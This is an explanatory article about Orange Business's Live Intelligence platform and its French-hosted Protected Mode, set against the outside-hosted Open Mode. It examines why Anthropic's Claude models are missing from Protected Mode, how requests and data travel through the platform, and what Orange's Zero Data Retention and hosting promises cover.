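# Orange's Protected Mode: French-hosted AI with OpenAI and Qwen models but not Anthropic's

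## What Orange launched and what The Next Web reported

Live Intelligence is a platform from the French company Orange Business that gives the staff of other companies access to AI models and agents from several developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, such as sorting help desk requests.) On 17 November 2026, Orange Business launched Protected Mode, a setting that keeps the models, agents, data and documents in France, in an environment that Orange itself runs. A week later, Constantin (2026), in *Orange's Protected Mode runs OpenAI and Qwen models, not Anthropic's*, reported for the technology news site The Next Web that the setting offers models from Mistral, LightOn, Alibaba's Qwen, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Customers who want Anthropic's Claude models have to use Open Mode, the platform's other setting, where the models run outside Orange.

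Every customer therefore has to decide which setting to use for each piece of work. Some work can go to either setting and some perhaps only to one, but a company can't tell which until it knows what Orange is offering.

### From internal tool to product

Orange, formerly France's state telephone company, is still mainly a telecommunications operator. It sells networks, cloud services, cybersecurity and AI to companies under the Orange Business brand. According to Orange Business, the group had 340 million customers in 26 countries and yearly revenues of 40.4 billion euros at the end of 2025. Orange Business puts its own headcount at 30,000.

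Live Intelligence began as something Orange made for itself. Its innovation teams wanted to change how the group worked, and more than 50,000 Orange employees had used the tool over the preceding year when Orange Business announced it as a product on 26 November 2024. (The starting date is a little blurred. In a later release about the Gulf states, Orange Business put the French launch in September 2024. Some customers may have had it before the announcement.)

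In 2024, Orange Business pitched an approved AI tool as an answer to "shadow AI", the practice of employees pasting company documents into free online chatbots without their employer's knowledge. The tool would be just as easy to use as those chatbots, with ready-made prompts for common jobs like summarising a document or writing up a meeting. Employers would get a dashboard showing which models their staff used, how many people used them and how much. Orange Business also claimed "significant efficiency gains" from its own staff's use, but gave no figures.

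At that time, Orange promised that data would stay in Europe. Protected Mode narrows this to France and makes Orange the operator. French hosting is not new at Orange, which announced a "sovereign" generative AI offer in March 2024. In June 2026, the product page for Orange Business' *Live Intelligence* already advertised a "Sovereign Space" on cloud infrastructure in France. It is unclear whether Protected Mode replaces that space, renames it or sits beside it, and existing customers who bought the older promise should ask Orange.

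In March 2026 Orange Business added tools for building and supervising agents to the platform, which began as a chat tool. It now has three parts: a Portal for ordinary users, a Studio where teams design complex agents, and a Console where the IT department monitors them all. Staff use the platform to draft texts, summarise documents or extract key facts from them, as Raby (2026) describes in *Orange lance un mode hébergé en France pour son IA d'entreprise* for the French site Univers Freebox. They can also load collections of company documents for a model to consult when it answers.

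Live Intelligence had more than 150 customers by November 2026, all of them outside Orange, the company told Constantin. This figure can't be combined with the 50,000 from 2024 to calculate a growth rate, because it counts organisations and the earlier one counts people in a single organisation. The newer figure does show that the product has real buyers, which was worth checking because Orange likes to cite its own use as a credential. *Orange Business boosts AI portfolio with new launches* (RCR Wireless, 2026) reports that Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, stressed that use again at the March launch.

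### Weights, developers and hosts

One developer's models can run on Orange's machines while another's may not, because running a model requires its weights. These are the enormous quantity of numbers that training adjusts until the model answers well, and they are stored in a file or set of files. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Similarly, making a film takes a studio, a crew and a great deal of money, but anyone with the recording and a projector can show it.

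Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. When an employee asks for a summary of a twenty-page supplier contract, the model processes the contract and produces the summary without any change to its weights. Training on the contract or storing it would be a separate step. Orange promises not to train on or store customers' data in either mode, and calls this promise Zero Data Retention.

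Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Mistral, a Paris company, had done this with Mistral Large 4 by the end of October 2026, as LeMagIT reported in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026). The licence may still restrict how a model is used. On the day Orange launched Protected Mode, it also published five open-weight language models that handle Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal, and made them free for non-commercial use only, according to ABC Bourse's *Orange met en avant une IA « de confiance »* (2026). A company can download those models but needs a further agreement to use them in its business.

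The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers reach the model over a network, on the developer's own servers or on those of a cloud company it works with. To stay with the comparison, the film streams and nobody gets the disc. Claude is a closed model. (The name "Open Mode" is unlucky here. It has nothing to do with open weights, and it is where Orange's customers find Claude.)

The company that develops a model need not be the one that hosts it. The developer trains the model, while the host runs it on its machines and receives the user's data, such as a contract, a question about it and the model's answer. When Orange runs a Qwen model in its own environment, the Chinese group Alibaba is the developer, but Orange is the host and handles the user's data. Alibaba's influence lies in how it trained the model, which is a different concern and calls for different checks.

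### The launch

Orange Business presented Protected Mode at OpenTech, a showcase Orange held from 17 to 19 November at its research campus in Châtillon, just outside Paris (Orange, 2026). Orange Business (2026) used the title of its release to advertise greater choice for organisations over their AI environment. It described the mode as "hosted in France and operated by Orange" (translated from the French quoted by ABC Bourse) and intended for uses that need more control over data processing. It made the mode available to all Live Intelligence customers on the day of the announcement.

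*Orange, AI protetta e nuove reti per le imprese* (Salerno, 2026), published in the Italian trade paper CorCom, gives the same date, French hosting and availability, as does Raby. There is no reason to doubt these details, but they all come from Orange's announcement, so the reports count as one piece of evidence. They establish what Orange has promised but do not verify it through an inspection of the machines.

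Constantin's article of 24 November goes further because she questioned an Orange Business spokesperson. The spokesperson gave her the two line-ups and the customer count, and acknowledged that Protected Mode does not at this stage hold SecNumCloud, the qualification that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI grants to trusted cloud services.

### The two line-ups

These are the developers in each mode as of 24 November 2026.

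| Developer | Protected Mode | Open Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | yes | yes |
| LightOn (France) | yes | not listed |
| Alibaba, with its Qwen models (China) | yes | not listed |
| Google (United States) | yes | yes |
| OpenAI (United States) | yes | yes |
| Anthropic, with its Claude models (United States) | not listed | yes |
| *Where the models run* | *France, in an environment run by Orange* | *Europe or Switzerland, outside Orange* |

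The table lists five developers for Protected Mode and four for Open Mode, yet Constantin describes Open Mode as having the wider choice of models. Both can be true, since a developer may offer one model in one mode and several in the other. The number of developers therefore doesn't show how much a customer gives up by staying in Protected Mode.

The three names that appear in both columns can also mislead, because "OpenAI" may refer to different models in Protected Mode and Open Mode. OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models, and so has Google, under different brand names. A company that likes how an OpenAI model reviews contracts in Open Mode may get a quite different model when it moves the contracts to Protected Mode, so it would have to repeat the trial there.

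The article's headline could also mislead someone who read nothing else. OpenAI and Qwen are two of the five developers whose models are in Protected Mode, and two of the other three are French. Orange itself hosts the OpenAI models there. Claude's absence from Protected Mode does not reflect a general refusal by Orange to deal with Anthropic. Orange sells the same customers access to Claude in Open Mode, on the same platform. Eight days before the launch, Lellouche (2026), in *Orange change complètement son application et intègre GPT, Claude, Gemini et Mistral*, reported for the French site Numerama that Orange's new consumer app included Claude alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

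Still, the headline points to a limitation that Orange's slogan leaves out. Anne-Marie Thiollet, the chief product and marketing officer of Orange Business, said at the launch that businesses "no longer want to choose" between the power of AI and the protection of their data. But a customer whose staff rely on Claude must choose between running the work on Claude and keeping it in Orange's French environment.

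### Who gets which mode

The customer decides which employees get each mode. An employee who has both can switch between them with one click, and activating Protected Mode costs nothing extra. Conversations and agents stay separate between the two modes.

If an employee in the legal department pastes a confidential draft into Open Mode, realises the mistake and switches to Protected Mode, the draft has already gone to a host outside Orange. Switching only changes where the next request goes. Because the two modes are a click apart, protecting a document depends on the employee noticing which one is active. A company that doesn't want to rely on this can give only Protected Mode to the people who handle its most sensitive files, but they would then lose Claude altogether, even for work that isn't sensitive.

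Because agents are kept separate between the two modes, a team that has built one in Open Mode, such as an agent that sorts incoming invoices, should not expect to find it in Protected Mode. The team should allow time to set it up again, possibly on a different model.

### What to ask Orange

Constantin names the developers in the line-ups but not the model versions. This is the largest gap for anyone who has to approve the use of Protected Mode, because test results, licences and safety testing apply to a particular version, and nobody can look them up for "a Google model".

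The "Mistral" in the table may or may not be Mistral Large 4. That model looks like a natural candidate for Protected Mode because its developer is French, its weights are public, and Orange Cyberdefense, the group's security company, intends to test it in depth, as LeMagIT reported. But a planned test by one Orange company doesn't show that another offers the model. The same article describes the model as weak at programming and good at cybersecurity, so whether it is the one offered would matter to both software and security teams, for opposite reasons.

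The spokesperson also told Constantin that Orange updates the line-up regularly, so the table above will go out of date. "Regularly" could mean every month or twice a year, and it is unclear how much warning customers get before Orange removes a model. A company that approves Protected Mode for a task should record the version it approved and the date, and ask Orange how it will learn of changes.

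The line-ups do not explain Anthropic's absence either. The most obvious possible reason is that Claude's weights are closed, but OpenAI and Google also have closed models, and both companies are on the Protected Mode list.

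## Why Anthropic's models are missing from Protected Mode

The most likely explanation is that Orange can't get Claude's weights, because Anthropic doesn't publish them. OpenAI and Google also keep their best-known models closed, but they publish the weights of other models, which Orange can download and run in France. This explanation is an inference from what the developers make available and from one interview with an Orange Business executive. Price, contract terms and a decision by Orange to exclude Anthropic all fit the facts less well, although contract terms could be part of the reason.

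### How to tell whether Orange can host a model

To run a model on its own machines, Orange needs a copy of the weights and permission to use them for paying customers. The quickest way to check is to see whether the developer has published the weights, usually on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The model's page there also lists the licence, which may rule out commercial use, as the licence for Orange's own Wolof models does.

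A developer may still supply a model under a private contract if the weights aren't public or the licence rules out commercial use. Mistral did not publish the weights of Mistral Medium 3 when it released the model in May 2025, but business customers could arrange to run it on their own machines. Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025) describes a related deal, which put Mistral's assistant for companies and its tools for building AI applications on OUTSCALE, the French software group's cloud. Oreus and LightOn's *Oreus Distributes LightOn’s AI on Its Sovereign Platform* (2025) announces a similar multi-year agreement, under which Oreus, another French host, sells a service that runs on LightOn's technology.

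Orange has made such deals. LightOn supplied technology for the version of Live Intelligence that Orange Business introduced in the Gulf states in 2025. In November 2026, Orange Cyberdefense announced that a partnership with Mistral gave it early access to a variant of Mistral Large 4 adapted for cybersecurity. So Orange may be able to get a model even if the public can't download it.

### What each developer makes available

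Several of the licences below are Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work, including in commercial products, as long as they keep its notices.

| Developer | Weights anyone can download | Licence of those weights | Hosting by private contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Some models, including Mistral Large 4 | Differs by model: Apache 2.0 for Large 3 (2025), research and other non-commercial use only for Large 2 (2024) | Yes, also for models it doesn't publish |
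| LightOn | Some models | Differs by model | Yes |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models, but not Qwen3-Max (2025) | Apache 2.0 for the open Qwen3 models (2025) | No known contract with Orange |
| Google | Gemma models, but not Gemini | Google's own terms for Gemma 3 (2025): commercial use allowed, some uses banned | Yes, Gemini can run in a customer's data centre |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss models, but not its main GPT models | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | No known contract for closed models on Orange's machines |
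| Anthropic | None | None | Amazon and Google run Claude on their clouds; no known contract for Orange's machines |

The licence column gives dated versions because developers change their terms between releases. Mistral is the clearest case. A host needed a further agreement to sell a service on the public release of Mistral Large 2, but a year and a half later it could do so freely with Large 3. Telecompaper's *Orange Cyberdefense to detect security vulnerabilities with Mistral's latest AI model* calls Large 4 open-weight, a term that doesn't specify the licence.

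The "Google" in Protected Mode is probably Gemma, which is simpler to host and needs no contract. It could in principle be Gemini, because since 2025 Google has sold a system, Google Distributed Cloud, that lets an organisation run Gemini in its own data centre.

Anthropic is the only one of these developers that has not published any model weights. Orange could have included a model from any of the others in Protected Mode by using published weights, provided the licence for that version allowed it.

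### How OpenAI's models reached Orange's machines

Orange's relationship with OpenAI began with the closed models. On 26 November 2024, the day Orange Business announced Live Intelligence as a product, Orange (2024) announced an agreement that gave it direct access to OpenAI's models, with data processed and hosted in European data centres, and early access to the newest models. Lo Nostro (2024), in *Orange signs deal with OpenAI to get access to pre-release AI models*, reported for Reuters that the partnership would run for several years and that Orange was the first European telecoms company with such direct access. Steve Jarrett, Orange's chief AI officer, said it made financial sense to pay OpenAI directly because its models were the most popular. He also claimed that Orange could influence OpenAI's plans for future models, which is hard to check from outside.

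Jarrett described the models as "served from secure infrastructure that's hosted in Europe". In other words, Orange would send requests to models running elsewhere, much as Open Mode does now. The announcement did not give Orange the weights of OpenAI's closed models.

In the same press release, Orange also announced plans that followed the other route. It would adapt Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to Wolof and Pulaar, two West African languages. Orange could retrain both models itself because their weights were public, but at that point OpenAI had no recent language model with public weights.

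That changed on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The numbers in their names are the approximate count of weights, in billions. On the same day, Orange (2025) announced that it would run both models on its own infrastructure, from large data centres in France to small on-premises servers, and use them to build on Live Intelligence. The larger model needs only one high-end graphics processor, so a company like Orange could easily host it.

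Orange had received the models before the public did. ActuIA, a French AI news site, attributed this early access to the 2024 agreement. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI announces new open weight, open source GPT models* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI listed Orange among its early partners, along with AI Sweden and the data company Snowflake. According to TelcoTitans' *Orange expands OpenAI tie-up to add weight to Africa focused models*, Orange claimed to be the only telecoms company with early access.

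Early access gave Orange time to test OpenAI's models, but Orange could have hosted them without it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, together with a usage policy, so any of Orange's competitors could download the same files from 5 August. Orange would likewise need no partnership with Anthropic if Anthropic published a model under a similar licence.

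OpenAI released two more open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. These sort text according to a written safety policy, for example to flag forbidden forum posts, so they can't replace a general assistant. Weak evidence suggests that gpt-oss had no general successor by spring 2026. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked for a new gpt-oss model trained on web pages collected up to April 2026. OpenAI may have released one in the months after that request. The "OpenAI" in Protected Mode is therefore most likely gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b or a newer open-weight model.

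### Why the same developer can mean a weaker model

OpenAI kept its most powerful models closed when it released gpt-oss, Fortune (2025) reported, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the open models "complementary to the other products that we release". This makes commercial sense, since OpenAI would lose customers if it released a free model as good as its paid ones.

The open models were still good for their time. OpenAI trained them with methods similar to those it used for o4-mini, a smaller closed model from 2025, according to *Introducing gpt-oss*. In OpenAI's own tests, summarised by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini at competition programming, general problem solving and using software tools. It did less well at fixing real software. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses actual bug reports, the two open models scored 60% and 62%, while o4-mini and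 the larger closed model o3 scored 68% to 69%, The Decoder reported.

Other differences would be more obvious to an office worker. The Decoder noted that the gpt-oss models handle only text, that their knowledge ends in June 2024, and that they are more prone to hallucination (stating false things as fact) than larger models. If an employee moves a contract review from an OpenAI model in Open Mode to gpt-oss in Protected Mode, the new model can't look at a scanned signature page or a site plan. Orange could add software that extracts the words from a scan, but the model still couldn't see the plan. The model also won't know about a 2025 change to a regulation unless the employee or the platform supplies the new text.

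OpenAI has released newer closed models since gpt-oss. The forum request already mentioned GPT-5.5 as a model from which OpenAI could train a new open one. If Orange uses the August 2025 gpt-oss, a customer in November 2026 is comparing it with closed models several generations newer.

In its 2025 announcement, Orange said it could customise the gpt-oss models and distil them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one on particular tasks. A distilled model can be cheap to run and quite good at its task but worse at everything else. OpenAI's test results apply only to the models it published, so customers should ask whether they are getting one of those or Orange's own version.

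Google's models are probably Gemini in Open Mode and Gemma in Protected Mode. Google builds Gemma from the same research as Gemini but makes it much smaller, and the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights. Gemma 3 can at least read images, so the scanned signature page would be less of a problem for it.

Mistral could be the exception. It publishes some of its most capable models, and its business includes letting others host them. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) argues that every enterprise should be able to "choose where the intelligence runs". Orange could be offering the same Mistral model in both modes, but it could also have chosen a small one for Protected Mode to save on hardware. Mistral is the most likely to give consistent results across the two modes, so customers who need that may want to ask about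 it first.

### Anthropic's reasons for keeping its weights

Anthropic guards its model weights chiefly for safety reasons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of these protections are meant to make the weights harder to steal. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief would struggle to copy such a large file unnoticed.

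The same worry applies to publishing the weights. Someone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who misuses Claude on its servers, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also questioned whether openness matters much in AI, calling it a "red herring" on the *Big Technology Podcast* in 2025. He argued that programmers can read open-source software and improve it piece by piece, but can't read a model's weights that way. Someone also has to host a large model and make it run fast, he said, whether or not its weights are public. When a competitor releases a model, he said, he cares about whether it is good.

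Someone has to host an open-weight model, but the customer can choose who. This is a strong argument for open weights, and Protected Mode illustrates it. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that organisations with sensitive data often can't send it to a closed model's servers, and that they don't want to depend on a supplier who can alter the model or its terms. A French company that likes Claude but must keep its files with a French host is in this position.

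The safety disagreement is about how much danger publishing a model's weights adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that most existing research had not measured this. Their argument is a good objection to sweeping claims about open models, but it is less reassuring about any particular new model, because a more capable one may add risks that its predecessors didn't, and developers can't take back weights they have published.

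This debate is somewhat less relevant to Orange's customers, because Orange needs only one copy of Claude, under contract, on machines it secures, rather than a public release. Anthropic already lets Amazon and Google run Claude on their clouds, so its safety policy evidently allows some outside hosts. But each new host gives thieves another place to try to steal the model, and Anthropic might reasonably require Orange to match the security of those much larger companies. It is unclear whether Orange has ever asked to host Claude.

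### Which explanation fits best

The most direct evidence about Orange's own rule comes from July 2026, four months before the launch. Fierce Network's *Orange creates internal AI cloud for employees, sells to businesses, too*, which draws on an interview with Orange Business's head of data and AI, Vincent Garnier, reports that customers who want a "sovereign option" on Live Intelligence must select an open-source model that Orange "has already secured". If Orange kept this rule for Protected Mode, Claude could not qualify, nor could Gemini or OpenAI's closed models.

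The sentence is imperfect evidence because it is the journalist's wording, not a direct quotation, and it describes the platform before Protected Mode existed. "Secured" might mean that Orange had checked the model for security problems, or simply that Orange had obtained it. "Open-source" is probably a loose term for open-weight. LightOn also doesn't clearly fit the rule, because the article lists its commercial product Paradigm separately from the open-source models. If Protected Mode offers Paradigm, Orange probably has a broader rule and accepts any model whose weights it can hold, whether through a public download or a contract with the supplier. Claude would still not qualify unless Anthropic signed such a contract.

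The line-ups fit this rule well. The four developers in Open Mode also supply Orange IAs, a free consumer service that Orange unveiled in November 2026. It is also open to people who aren't Orange customers. Olcina (2026) reported in *Orange annonce une app gratuite tout-en-un qui permet de discuter avec ChatGPT*, for the French site 01net, that users can choose a model, let the service choose one or compare several answers. A paid version, Orange IAs Plus, offers more advanced models for 10 euros a month. Orange promises not to pass users' identities to the model suppliers and says that users' conversations won't train the models. The promise to withhold identities suggests that the suppliers do receive the conversations.

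So Claude is missing only where Orange must run the models itself, which suggests a practical obstacle rather than a rejection of Anthropic. The omission was also not a sudden reversal, since RCR Wireless' *We have some muscle* described Live Intelligence in June 2026 as a vendor-neutral platform with a button to switch between models from the same four developers.

The more plausible explanation is that Orange chose to run every model in Protected Mode itself, which excludes any developer that won't hand over its weights. Orange could have made that choice without thinking about Anthropic at all. It might also be happy to resell Claude but prefer to keep it out of its most protected setting, which is harder to rule out than a broader rejection. Perhaps it doesn't want to depend on an American supplier there, but it included models from OpenAI and Google, which are also American, as well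 as Qwen from China.

There is some evidence that price affects Orange's use of Claude, but it concerns Orange's own staff rather than Protected Mode. Garnier told Fierce Network that Claude is "very expensive", which worries Orange's chief financial officer, and that employees need a compelling reason to use it. Orange still offers Claude to its employees, to business customers in Open Mode and to the public in Orange IAs, though the free consumer version may well use one of the cheaper Claude models. Price could still explain Claude's absence from Protected Mode if Anthropic had offered to install Claude at Orange for more than Orange would pay, but there is no public evidence of such an offer.

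The remaining possible explanation is contract terms. Anthropic's models would be missing whether Anthropic doesn't supply its weights to hosts like Orange or the two companies failed to agree on terms. The first is more likely, because it doesn't require a secret negotiation and because Orange doesn't appear to host OpenAI's closed models either, despite a partnership with OpenAI that dates from 2024.

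If Orange confirmed that the "Google" in Protected Mode is Gemini, that could overturn this ranking. Orange would then already be hosting a closed model under a private contract, so closed weights alone would no longer explain Claude's absence. The reason would have to be that Anthropic, unlike Google, had not agreed to such an arrangement, or that Orange had not sought one. Knowing the version name, which a customer needs for its own trials, would also help explain why Claude is missing.

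For now, a company that wants Claude in Protected Mode is asking for more than a routine model addition. Orange can add another open-weight model whenever the licence allows it and it has the machines to run it, but adding Claude would also require Anthropic's agreement.

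## Where a request goes in each mode

If an employee asks Live Intelligence to summarise a confidential supplier contract, Protected Mode should keep the contract with Orange in France, while Open Mode sends it to an outside host. For Claude, that host has been Google, not Anthropic. The request also passes through several other systems between the employee's screen and the model, and Orange has published much less about those.

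The most detailed public account is Orange Business' *Service Description for Live Intelligence* (2026), a contract document from March. It predates Protected Mode and divides the platform into a Main Space, which closely resembles today's Open Mode, and a Sovereign Space. Like Protected Mode, the Sovereign Space ran in Orange's French data centres, but it cost extra and had only one model, LightOn's Alfred. It is unclear how many of the March terms still apply, but they are a fairly good guide to Open Mode and a weaker one to Protected Mode.

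### Login, portal and gateway

The employee first logs in through Keycloak, an open-source program for checking users' identities that Orange requires everyone to use. A company can add a second check, such as a code on a phone. It can also pay Orange to connect Keycloak to the company's own login system, so employees can use their normal work accounts. If Microsoft runs that system, Microsoft learns who logged in and when, but it doesn't receive the contract.

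Next, the employee attaches the contract in the Portal, the browser chat page. Sources differ on where the Portal runs. Orange Business stated in a March contract document that Google Cloud hosted the whole service except the Sovereign Space. In June, RCR Wireless reported that the platform ran on Cloud Avenue, Orange's own cloud, in Grenoble. Orange may have moved it in between, or the article may describe only the French part. Orange's document is better evidence of what it owed its customers, but it is older.

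This matters for Protected Mode because users can switch modes with one click, which suggests that the two modes share at least part of the Portal. Constantin says Orange runs the protected environment across its data centres and Cloud Avenue. If the shared page still ran on Google's machines, the contract could pass through Google on its way to Orange's model, possibly without leaving France, since Google has data centres in the Paris region. There is no evidence that this happens, but customers should ask Orange which machines receive an attachment in Protected Mode. Their IT staff can check part of the answer by looking at which addresses the browser contacts during an upload.

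The Portal sends the request to a model gateway, a program that forwards it to the chosen model. RCR Wireless reported that Orange uses open-source gateways. The routes for the two modes must separate here at the latest, with the gateway sending a Protected Mode request to a model on Orange's machines and an Open Mode request to an outside host. In the Main Space, administrators could turn each model on or off for the whole company, for one part of it or for a single user. A company could block a particular host by turning off every model that runs there.

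### What travels with the question

The model receives the employee's question along with any attachments, the earlier conversation and any passages the platform adds from the company's documents. The service description lists these because Orange charged for the Main Space partly by the length of each request. An employee who attaches a contract and then asks three follow-up questions may send its text to the host four times.

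The platform finds the added passages through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a company loads its documents, software cuts them into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the employee asks which suppliers can end their contracts at a month's notice, the software turns the question into an embedding too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from a few paragraphs without reading all the contracts.

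To summarise one contract, the employee should attach the whole file rather than rely on retrieval, because a clause that the search misses may not reach the model.

Loading the contract for retrieval also creates more copies to protect, because the platform stores the passages and their embeddings. A second model has to produce the embeddings, and Orange doesn't name it in its published line-ups. For Protected Mode to be French-hosted as promised, that model and the stored passages must be in France too.

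A connector links the platform to a company's other software, so employees needn't upload every file themselves. In December 2025, Orange Business offered an optional connector that imported documents from SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system. Importing a contract copies it and leaves the original in SharePoint. If the company uses the cloud version of SharePoint, Microsoft still has the original, and Protected Mode can protect only the copy. Raby reports that connectors are separate in the two modes, so a company should expect to set them up and approve them for each.

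An agent can send requests along this route several times for one task. An agent that compares the contract with a standard template might call the model, retrieve the template, call the model again and save its findings in another program. Orange builds its agents with LangChain and LangGraph, open-source toolkits from the American company LangChain.

Developers who use the Studio also get LangSmith, LangChain's tool for monitoring agents. Such tools normally record the input and output of each step to help developers find errors. Those records may well include text from the contract, and would then be another copy that someone has to delete. In Orange Business's announcement, LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, spoke of "hosting within Orange Business infrastructure", so Orange should hold the records, not LangChain.

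### The machine that runs the model

In Open Mode, a model is not always hosted by the company that developed it. Orange Business' *Appendix to the Service Description* (2026) states that, as of February, three versions of Claude Sonnet ran in Google's Belgian region and OpenAI's models ran in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Orange also planned to run three Mistral models in Google's Dutch region. The March list of subcontractors is consistent with this, since it includes Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Mistral.

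An employee who picks Mistral in Open Mode because the company is French may be sending the contract to Google in the Netherlands. Orange may have changed where it hosts models since then, as it apparently has before. Its undated user terms, Orange Business' *General and Specific Terms of Use (GSTU) Live Intelligence*, place Gemini 2.0 Flash in Paris, while the February list places it in the Netherlands. A company that cares which country its requests go to should ask Orange to announce such moves in advance.

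In Protected Mode, Orange has to provide the hardware itself. The main constraint is memory, because the graphics processors that run a model need quick access to all its weights. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

Take gpt-oss-120b, one of the OpenAI models that Orange could host. It has about 117 billion weights, and OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits each:

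117 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 62 billion bytes, or 62 GB.

The actual file is slightly larger because OpenAI keeps a small share of the weights at 16 bits. Its model card lists 116.8 billion weights and a size of 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB. Either size fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, as ActuIA's *Orange and OpenAI a strategic alliance for sovereign and responsible AI* also notes. Each request uses some of the remaining 15 GB or so as working space, and a long contract uses more than a short question.

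If OpenAI had stored every weight at 16 bits, the model would need 234 GB (117 billion × 16 ÷ 8). Three 80 GB processors would have only 6 GB of working space left among them, so a host would probably use four.

Orange planned to use Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell processors for Live Intelligence, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business strengthens its strategic alliance with NVIDIA around a sovereign AI*. A standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the model, but one processor could not serve the staff of 150 customers at busy times, so Orange would need to run many copies of the model.

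Orange may be running another OpenAI model, but the same calculation works for any model whose size and storage format a customer knows. The format also affects quality. OpenAI used the 4.25-bit format in the later stages of gpt-oss's training, so the model's published test results apply to the compact version. If Orange compresses another developer's model to save memory, that model may score slightly lower than its published results.

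A Qwen model's weights can't send a contract to Alibaba by themselves. The contract could leave only if the software around the model opened an outside connection, which Orange can block and log.

### What Zero Data Retention can mean

The answer returns to the Portal and normally becomes part of the employee's conversation history. This is hard to reconcile with Zero Data Retention, Orange's promise to store no customer data. Orange Business advertises conversation history and document upload on its product page, and both require storing some data. It also promises there that Orange won't reuse customers' data to train models, but it doesn't mention zero retention.

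Orange Business' *Privacy Notice on the Protection of Personal Data*, which is undated but predates Protected Mode, allows employees' questions to be stored for six months and company documents for as long as the customer uses the service.

Orange also kept the text of questions and answers for six months for its own purposes, to compile usage statistics and catch users who break the terms of service. Under the notice, Orange Business is the data controller for both purposes, which in EU law means it decides why and how personal data is processed.

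The new promise can't be literally true of the whole platform unless Orange has removed the history. More likely, it means the machine running the model discards the question and answer once it has responded, while the Portal keeps a copy for the employee. Orange might instead mean that it keeps nothing for its own purposes. If so, it must have stopped storing text for statistics and misuse checks, and the privacy notice is out of date. The difference matters a lot to the legal department, because the contract would be gone within seconds if the promise covers the whole platform, but could stay in the history for six months if it doesn't.

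Keeping no history would also have a drawback. If an employee uploads the wrong contract, the company may need the history to find out what the employee sent and when.

It is also unclear whether the promise binds the outside hosts in Open Mode, since Constantin's article describes only what Orange does. A company that buys access to several models normally has to arrange zero retention with each supplier, as Blumenfeld explains in *How we handle Zero Data Retention (ZDR) in LiveKit* (2026). Some suppliers offer it by default, while others require a form, a more expensive plan or a change of settings. Orange may have made these arrangements with Google and OpenAI, but customers can't easily check with either company because the March terms prohibit them from contacting any model supplier about the service.

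The customer's contract with Orange should therefore settle the following points:

- Which copies the promise covers. Besides questions and answers, there are attachments, passages and embeddings for retrieval, agent records, system logs and backups.
- How long Orange may keep each of these, for what purpose, and who may read them.
- Which outside hosts have agreed to the same limits, by name, and whether they make exceptions for misuse checks.
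- When Orange deletes everything after the customer leaves. In Orange Business' *EU Cloud*, the terms for changing suppliers, customers get 30 days to retrieve their data, after which Orange erases it "within a reasonable time". A fixed number of days would be better.

The company should also ask what its staff may upload. Orange Business' *General and Specific Terms of Use (GSTU) Live Intelligence Sovereign Space* (2025) barred banking data and sensitive personal data, such as health records, even though Orange processed everything in France. The Main Space had the same rule. Supplier contracts often include bank details, so if Orange has kept the rule for Protected Mode, the employee could break it by uploading an ordinary contract.

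### How data can still leave France

Even if Orange hosts the model exactly as promised, other functions and people can move data out of the protected environment.

| Way out | What could leave | How an administrator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search terms based on the contract, such as the supplier's name | The model can answer a question about that morning's news |
| Connectors and agents | Documents or results that an agent saves in foreign software | The other program's access log shows the connector's activity |
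| Customer support | Anything a support worker can open | Orange supplies a record of who opened what |
| Switching to Open Mode | Text or files that the employee uploads again | The usage report shows that employee using outside models |
| The company's own applications | Answers that an application passes on to another service | The company's network logs show where the application sends data |

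The product page lists web search, but it is unclear whether Protected Mode includes it. In February, only some of OpenAI's models on the platform could search the web. Each search used 14 units, Orange's measure of usage, while a short question to GPT-4.1-mini used about 1.3. A sudden rise in an employee's usage could therefore indicate a web search, though a long document can use just as many units. Orange counted requests instead of units in the Sovereign Space. If it does the same in Protected Mode, searches won't stand out in the usage figures, and asking a model about the news is the better test. A company that finds search switched on should ask Orange which search engine receives the search terms and whether an administrator can turn search off.

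Support access is the hardest for customers to notice. The March service description lists an Orange affiliate in Mauritius that provides customer support and may process all types of customer data, under standard EU contract clauses for transfers abroad. The list makes no exception for the Sovereign Space. If a support worker in Mauritius opens the contract, its contents have left France even though the file is still stored there.

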